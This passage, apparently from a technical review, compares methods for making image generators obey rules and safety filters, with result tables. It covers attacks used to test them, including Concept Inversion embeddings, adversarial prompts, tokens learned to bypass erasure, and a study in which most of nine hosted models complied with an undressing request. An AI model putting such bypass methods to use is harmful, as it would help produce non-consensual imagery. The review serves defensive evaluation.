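The researchers call these molecules "non-toxic", which is too strong. The five groups are the most frequent alerts from a longer list that chemists use to screen out unsuitable drug candidates. The program enforces the five-group list exactly, but the list is only a rough guide to toxicity, since a molecule can avoid all five groups and still be poisonous.

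A strict rule can also reduce how many new molecules a model generates. In another test, the researchers set a limit of 3.0 on a score for how hard a molecule is to synthesise. The base model generated 345 new molecules, but 89 per cent of all its molecules exceeded the limit. Neuro-Symbolic Diffusion never exceeded it but generated only 36 new molecules, or 121 when the researchers relaxed the limit to 4.5.

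The method found collision-free routes for robots sharing a building in 100 per cent of cases with three robots, 96 per cent with six and 93 per cent with nine. An earlier multi-robot planning method succeeded in 45 per cent of cases with nine. The paper describes its outputs as "certifiably consistent" with the rules, but the guarantee again requires convexity, which these routes lack. An operator could still use the system safely by checking each plan and rejecting any that fail.

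### Putting the rule into training

A model that had learned the rule would need less correction. Constrained dual training, a method from 2024, adds limits to the training objective. The operator supplies examples of the desired data, and training is designed to keep the model's output distribution within a set distance of the examples' distribution. Each limit has a weight, called the dual variable. Like λ in Neuro-Symbolic Diffusion, the weight rises while the model exceeds the limit. It falls when the model is well within the limit.

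Such a limit applies to the outputs as a whole, so it is useful for making a rare class appear more often but cannot ensure that any one sample has the right porosity. Zampini and colleagues object that training-time enforcement in general cannot guarantee that each sample follows the rules, and add that a new or changed rule requires retraining the model.

Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026), in *Integration Matters*, identify another weakness in earlier methods of fine-tuning on constraints, which measure violations on real examples with added noise. The real examples obey the rule, so when the noise is low, the model's estimate usually does too, and training has almost nothing to correct. During sampling, a mistake made at a noisy early step can last until the end, and training has not prepared the model to repair it.

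Their method, IMCD, has the model generate complete samples during training, which researchers call rollouts. Each rollout starts from pure noise and follows the same steps as normal sampling. The program measures the violation in the finished sample and traces it back through every step to update a small set of added weights. The loss is:

denoising loss + κ × violation, with κ = denoising loss / (violation + 0.00001)

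The program treats κ as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient. If the denoising loss is 0.2 and the average violation is 0.01, κ is about 20, so the denoising and violation terms each contribute about 0.2. As violations become rarer, κ rises, so the few that remain still influence training.

IMCD needs a differentiable function that returns zero for a permitted sample and a positive number for a violation, but it doesn't need a formula for the boundary of the permitted region. It also uses the function's gradient during sampling, at a strength that the model learns for each sample and noise level.

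Liang and colleagues criticise methods that correct samples only during sampling, whether by projection or by gradient. A correction can make the half-finished sample unlike anything in the model's training, so the model's next prediction is unreliable. Using fewer steps makes the problem worse because each correction has to be larger. In their example, simulated balls jerk unrealistically when corrected to avoid collisions.

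That example comes from a gradient method, so it is not direct evidence against projection. PDM's results support the criticism only slightly. Its human motions had an FID of 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a conditional model with the same architecture, and its routes on the path task were about as long as the conditional model's.

In tests with bouncing balls and traffic scenes, Liang and colleagues report that IMCD satisfied the constraints better than earlier methods, with competitive sample quality. They also show that, in theory, the probability of a violation approaches zero as the noise does. But a real sampler takes a limited number of steps and stops at a small positive noise level, so this result does not guarantee that every sample satisfies the constraints. IMCD also assumes that all the training data obey the rule. PDM does not make this assumption, which is why it could produce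 porosities and a strength of gravity that were missing from its training data.

### Rules that a program can compute

All of these methods except dual training need a program that can calculate whether, or by how much, a sample breaks the rule. A program can count dark pixels, measure the distance between a path and an obstacle, or search a molecule for an aldehyde. There is no such calculation for "no violence", because the same red pixels can be blood, paint or ketchup, and a punch can be part of an assault, a boxing match or a play. Even people who see the whole image may disagree about whether it breaks the rule.

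The operator therefore has to use a classifier as a surrogate, so any guarantee covers only the classifier's output. Suppose 40 per cent of the images for some set of prompts are violent, and the classifier misses 5 per cent of those but never flags a harmless one. If the operator discards every flagged image, the remaining violent images make up 2 per cent of the original total and the harmless ones 60 per cent. About 3 per cent of the delivered images are therefore violent, although all of them passed the check. Correcting images using gradients could do worse than discarding them because, as with PNO, the correction may satisfy the classifier without removing the violence.

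An operator can sometimes replace part of a vague rule with a narrower, exact one. For example, to protect a person in a particular photograph, the rule could require every output to be at least a set distance from that photograph in pixel values. The projection is easy to compute because it only has to move images that are too close directly away from the photograph, much as Shielded Diffusion does. However, the rule can still allow a mirrored copy, which shows the same face but can be far from the original in pixel values.

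## How do the methods compare, and do they work together?

All the methods for enforcing a rule like "no nudity" let some violations through. Most papers offer an operator limited help in choosing among them, because they compare a new method mainly with others of its own kind. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that change the prompt, the guidance or the weights, testing them all on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same prompts and judges. One of the methods, a soft prompt also called PromptGuard, is the paper's own.

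### One test of all three approaches

The violation rates in this table come from LlavaGuard, a safety checker built on a multimodal model. The average also covers political and disturbing prompts. The CLIP scores are for harmless COCO captions. SafeGen fine-tunes the self-attention layers, which do not take the prompt as input.

| Method | What it changes | Sexual | Violent | Average | CLIP score | Seconds per image |
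|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 72.2% | 43.7% | 38.5% | 26.5 | 1.4 |
| POSI | Prompt text | 46.2% | 24.5% | 22.7% | 25.0 | 6.2 |
| PromptGuard | Prompt embedding | 3.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% | 26.0 | 1.4 |
| SLD Strong | Guidance | 44.0% | 17.0% | 18.2% | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| SLD Max | Guidance | 33.3% | 16.8% | 15.6% | 24.3 | 7.1 |
| UCE | Weights | 11.3% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 25.4 | 6.0 |
| SafeGen | Weights | 11.5% | 41.5% | 20.9% | 26.6 | 1.4 |

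PromptGuard has the lowest violation rates and adds almost nothing to the generation time, but its developers ran the test and chose its settings. The violation rate on sexual prompts varied erratically with one of these settings, the weight that training puts on avoiding unsafe images. It was 12 per cent at a weight of 0.4, 30.5 per cent at 0.5 and 9 per cent at 0.6. An operator who trains a new soft prompt without trying many settings could end up with a much worse one.

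How the other methods rank depends on the type of harm. UCE let through about a third as much sexual content as SLD Max but slightly more violence. SafeGen matched UCE on sexual prompts but barely affected violence, even though Yuan and colleagues had retrained it on their own data.

The two judges also give different results for political prompts. The second judge, an older classifier, flagged 36 per cent of the unprotected model's images and 37 per cent of SLD Max's as violations, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that every rival method handles political content poorly. LlavaGuard flagged 22 per cent of the unprotected model's images and 8 per cent of SLD Max's, which puts SLD Max almost level with PromptGuard at 7 per cent.

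The times are the least reliable column. UCE edits the model's weights, which should add no work per image, but Yuan and colleagues point out that it looks slow because its code doesn't use the optimised library that runs some of the other models. SLD's times are probably inflated too. Here it takes five times as long as the unprotected model, but Na and colleagues measured an increase of only 44 per cent. Yuan and colleagues' claim that PromptGuard is 3.8 times faster than earlier moderation methods appears to come from an average that includes these SLD times.

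Fine-tuning requires computation once, while most changes to sampling add computation for every image, as *TEA* (2026) points out. *TEA* says fine-tuning methods often require a lot of computation, but erasing a single concept can be quick. S-GRACE takes about four minutes, while SLD added 1.7 seconds per image in Na and colleagues' test. On similar hardware, S-GRACE would therefore take less total time after about 140 images. Guidance would be better suited to a long list of concepts that keeps changing, because every change to the weights requires another edit and another check for damage.

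Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, compared nine methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts from their own set of 6,432. They generated two images per prompt and counted a violation if either contained the specific risky element that annotators had listed for that prompt. This makes the rates look high, because a model that fails on half of its images would fail on 75 per cent of the prompts if the two images were independent. The count also excludes any other prohibited content in the images.

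SPEED, which is related to UCE, reduced the violation rate for political figures from 91 to 20 per cent, but its rate for copyrighted characters was 85 per cent, slightly above the unprotected model's 83. UCE reduced the rate to 24 per cent for political figures and 55 per cent for characters. RECE had the lowest violation rate of the three for violence, at 20 per cent compared with 74 for the unprotected model, but applying it to characters or political figures made the model unusable. Negative prompts, SLD and SAFREE left the model usable in every test, and each lowered the CLIP score by about one point.

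### Adding guidance to a fine-tuned model

An operator can easily use fine-tuning and guidance together. Shin and colleagues tested this by adding SLD's Medium setting and SAFREE to DUO, which trains on pairs of safe and unsafe images, using the same prompts as in their test of DUO alone. A lower β lets DUO move the model further from the original.

The table gives defence success rates. In the last two columns, an embedding recovered from the fine-tuned model replaces the lists of unwanted words that SLD and SAFREE normally use.

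| Target and β | DUO alone | With SLD | With SAFREE | With SLD, recovered | With SAFREE, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, 2,000 | 44.2% | 48.4% | 56.8% | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| Nudity, 1,000 | 71.6% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| Nudity, 500 | 92.6% | 93.7% | 84.2% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Nudity, 250 | 89.7% | 94.7% | 93.7% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Violence, 2,000 | 18.7% | 58.0% | 57.3% | 76.0% | 83.3% |
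| Violence, 1,000 | 61.3% | 76.0% | 79.3% | 88.0% | 94.7% |
| Violence, 500 | 75.3% | 77.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 93.3% |
| Violence, 250 | 60.7% | 56.0% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 74.0% |

On nudity at β = 500, adding SLD to DUO reduced violations by one across 95 prompts, while adding SAFREE increased them by eight. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuned model no longer responding to words like "nudity". For SLD, the formula supports this explanation, because the safety term vanishes if the model treats the unwanted words like an empty prompt.

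The explanation works less well for SAFREE, which uses the text encoder to find and remove the unsafe part of a prompt, because DUO does not change the encoder. Perhaps DUO partly relies on the unsafe words as a cue to produce a safe picture, and SAFREE removes that cue, but the experiment cannot show whether this is true.

Prompt-based guidance still helped some fine-tuned models, so the paper's title overstates its results by calling such guidance "ineffective" for them. On violence, ordinary SLD raised the defence success rate from 61 to 76 per cent at β = 1,000 and from 19 to 58 per cent at β = 2,000. Fine-tuning had changed these models less, so SLD's words presumably still had their usual effect. Combining DUO with SLD also changed the images less than heavier fine-tuning did. With SLD at β = 1,000, the LPIPS distance from the original images was 0.22, while DUO alone needed β = 500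 for the same protection and had a distance of 0.37.

Shin and colleagues give no results for SLD or SAFREE on the unmodified model, so the table cannot show how much DUO contributes to each combination. In Na and colleagues' nudity test, SLD alone had a defence success rate of 76 per cent, well above the 48 per cent for SLD with DUO at β = 2,000. Light fine-tuning may make SLD less effective against nudity, although the SLD settings may also have differed.

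Shin and colleagues recovered an embedding for nudity by running Concept Inversion, one of the attacks used in DUO's tests, on 77 nude images from the original model. This took about 15 minutes per model. An attacker would put the embedding in the prompt, but SLD and SAFREE can use it as a description of what to avoid.

At β = 500, this raised the defence success rate on nudity to 97.9 per cent with SLD and 96.8 per cent with SAFREE, but the LPIPS distance also rose from 0.30 to 0.44 with both. Lighter fine-tuning, at β = 2,000, gave a better balance. SLD with the recovered embedding was then about as safe as DUO alone at β = 500, for both nudity and violence. Its LPIPS distance was almost the same for nudity but much smaller for violence, at 0.21 compared with 0.37.

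An embedding recovered at β = 500 also worked at the other three values, with defence success rates of at least 90 per cent, so an operator may not need a new one after every round of training. But the same embedding still makes the original model produce nudity, so a developer who released it with the weights would give attackers a prompt they could use for that purpose.

Guidance based on the image as it forms avoids the problem of relying on the prompt's wording. Na and colleagues combined DUO models with STG, which adjusts the prompt embedding according to a score for the image. On violence, STG outperformed the other training-free methods they added to DUO, both with adversarial prompts and with tokens learned specifically to bypass DUO.

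SLD also combines well with filtered training data. Schramowski and colleagues found that its reduction added to the one from filtering in Stable Diffusion 2.0. The filter was a classifier, according to *A Concept is More Than a Word*, and it probably left the model with enough of a representation of nudity for SLD to subtract. In Yuan and colleagues' test, the next version, 2.1, still had a violation rate of 53 per cent on sexual prompts, compared with 72 per cent for version 1.4. On violent prompts, the rate was 41 per cent for 2.1 and 44 per cent for 1.4, so guidance had nearly as much to remove in the later version.

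Several soft prompts can work together too. Yuan and colleagues trained a new one for self-harm and added it to their original four, which covered sexual, violent, political and disturbing content. The violation rate on self-harm prompts was 44.5 per cent without protection, 14.5 per cent with the original four and 10.3 per cent with all five. With only the new soft prompt, the rate was 23.5 per cent, higher than with the original four, even though those had not been trained for self-harm. This suggests that much of the original four's effect comes from making pictures tamer in general.

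### What newer generators change

Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes separate predictions with and without the prompt. Some newer models, including a version of FLUX, avoid this through guidance distillation, which trains a student network to produce its teacher's guided prediction in one run instead of two. For an entry with u = 0.10, c = 0.30 and a scale of 7.5, the student would learn to output 1.60 directly.

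Distillation roughly halves the computation, but it removes the separate u that a negative prompt replaces and that SLD subtracts from n. An operator can run the student a second time with the unwanted text and subtract the result, but this uses up the time distillation saved, and the formula then exaggerates a difference between two predictions that already include guidance. Changing the weights or the embedding avoids this problem. STG also works without a separate u, because it needs only the estimate of the finished image.

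Weight edits have a different problem in models that merge text and image attention. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every cross-attention layer receives the same vector for a given token, and UCE's formula relies on this vector, x, being fixed. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX put text and image tokens into one sequence, where each token can attend to all the others. After the first such layer, the vector for "nudity" also depends on the image being generated and the noise level, so there is no single x to use in the formula.

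Fine-tuning doesn't need a fixed x, but older fine-tuning methods may still be less effective on flow-matching models. In Sun and colleagues' test on one such model, ESD removed a much smaller share of the nudity than in its original test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, although the two tests counted nudity differently.

Newer models may also need more protection. On their prompt set, Zhang and colleagues found an average violation rate of 79 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 89 for FLUX and 92 for Stable Diffusion 3, and they conclude that more capable models tend to be riskier. However, they had kept only prompts that produced the intended content on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, which raises the rates for those two. HiDream and CogView4, two other recent models that were not used in the selection, still had rates of 90 and 88 per cent, so the selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

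Autoregressive generators need more adaptation because they build an image from tokens instead of removing noise. They predict the tokens one after another from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model predicts words. At each position, the network gives every possible token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A negative prompt still works because an operator can combine two sets of scores with the same formula used for two noise predictions.

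Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, adapted ESD's training target to these scores:

target scores = u − η(c − u)

Here c contains the scores with a prompt for the unwanted concept, and u contains the scores with an empty prompt. Suppose a token that would continue a logo scores 4 with the concept prompt and 1 with the empty one. With η = 2, its target is 1 − 2 × (4 − 1) = −5. A token for a plain wall that scores 2 with both prompts keeps its score.

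This works only if both sets of scores refer to the same half-finished image. Diffusion models meet this condition because the network makes both predictions from one latent. EAR, an earlier autoregressive method, generated a separate image for each prompt. The two images soon differ in ways unrelated to the concept, and c − u includes those differences. When Shakibania and colleagues tried this on a model called Liquid, the images became incoherent before the Coca-Cola logo had disappeared.

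Obliviate generates one image with the unwanted prompt, computes both sets of scores at every position in it, and trains on all positions at once. The student model learns to match the full set of target probabilities, not just the most likely token, because many different tokens can produce nearly the same logo. Training on only the most likely token removed about as much nudity but raised the FID to 23.2, compared with 15.4 for Obliviate and 14.2 for the original model.

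On Ring-A-Bell prompts, NudeNet found nudity in 92 per cent of Liquid's images. An adapted version of SLD reduced this to 59 per cent, a negative prompt to 36 and Obliviate to 3. Gore was harder to remove. Obliviate reduced the share of gory images from 88 to 39 per cent on Liquid but only from 95 to 78 on another model, Janus-Pro.

The best wording depended on the concept. A long description worked better than a short one for nudity, but worse for Coca-Cola. On a third model, Emu3-Gen, the logo remained in 4 per cent of the images after training with "Coca-Cola logo" and in 91 per cent after training with a detailed description of its lettering. The method was also less effective at erasing several objects at once. On Janus-Pro, neither object remained recognisable when the researchers erased two, but the average recognition rate was 48 per cent when they erased five. They did not test attacks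 that adapt to Obliviate.

### Who can switch a method off

Shakibania and colleagues consider erasure much harder to circumvent than SLD or SAFREE. This is true of a downloaded model, because undoing an erasure takes further fine-tuning or a learned embedding, not just a change to the code. But if the developer has already published the unedited weights, a user can download those instead, so erasure helps most when done before the first release.

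Users of a hosted service can't switch off any of the three methods, because they only send prompts or pictures and receive images. They can try to get around the protection, and the operator can respond by changing it. For such a service, how well each method resists attack matters more than whether the protection is in the weights or the code.

Many people use open models in a third way, through a website someone else has built around one. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hosts 1.5 million such applications, called Spaces, which anyone can use in a browser. The developer of each Space chooses its safeguards, so its users have no more control over them than users of a closed service do. IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes* quotes Paul Bouchaud of the non-profit AI Forensics as saying that the platform adds no safeguards and that most developers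 don't either.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, tested the nine models behind the Spaces that Hugging Face's default ranking listed as most relevant in the image-editing category. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and the instruction "Same pose, same face, but topless". Seven of the nine complied. The request was undisguised, so even a simple safeguard could have stopped it.

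The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter to Hugging Face that cites the result and asks what the company is doing to protect women and children. The letter describes the work as a test of nine Spaces, but the researchers prompted the models behind them. The test therefore showed that the models' own weights offered little protection, but it did not cover safeguards in the Spaces' code.

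Bouchaud and Semenzin separately collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent of these Spaces checked the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The language model may have misread some of the code, but it would have to be wrong very often to change the finding that such checks are rare.

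Bouchaud and Semenzin also set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests and returned an error message instead of an image. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different submissions, of which 73 per cent were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7 per cent targeted a minor. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. It could also be too high, because people who got an error may have reworded their request and tried again. The Spaces did not record users' identities, so a few persistent people could account for many of the submissions.

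The platform could also test Spaces before or after developers publish them. According to its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics has since built a prototype that automatically checks whether an application can produce non-consensual intimate images, and has used it to find Spaces on Hugging Face that can. A check like this could keep an unprotected model off a public website, but it would not affect copies people have already downloaded.
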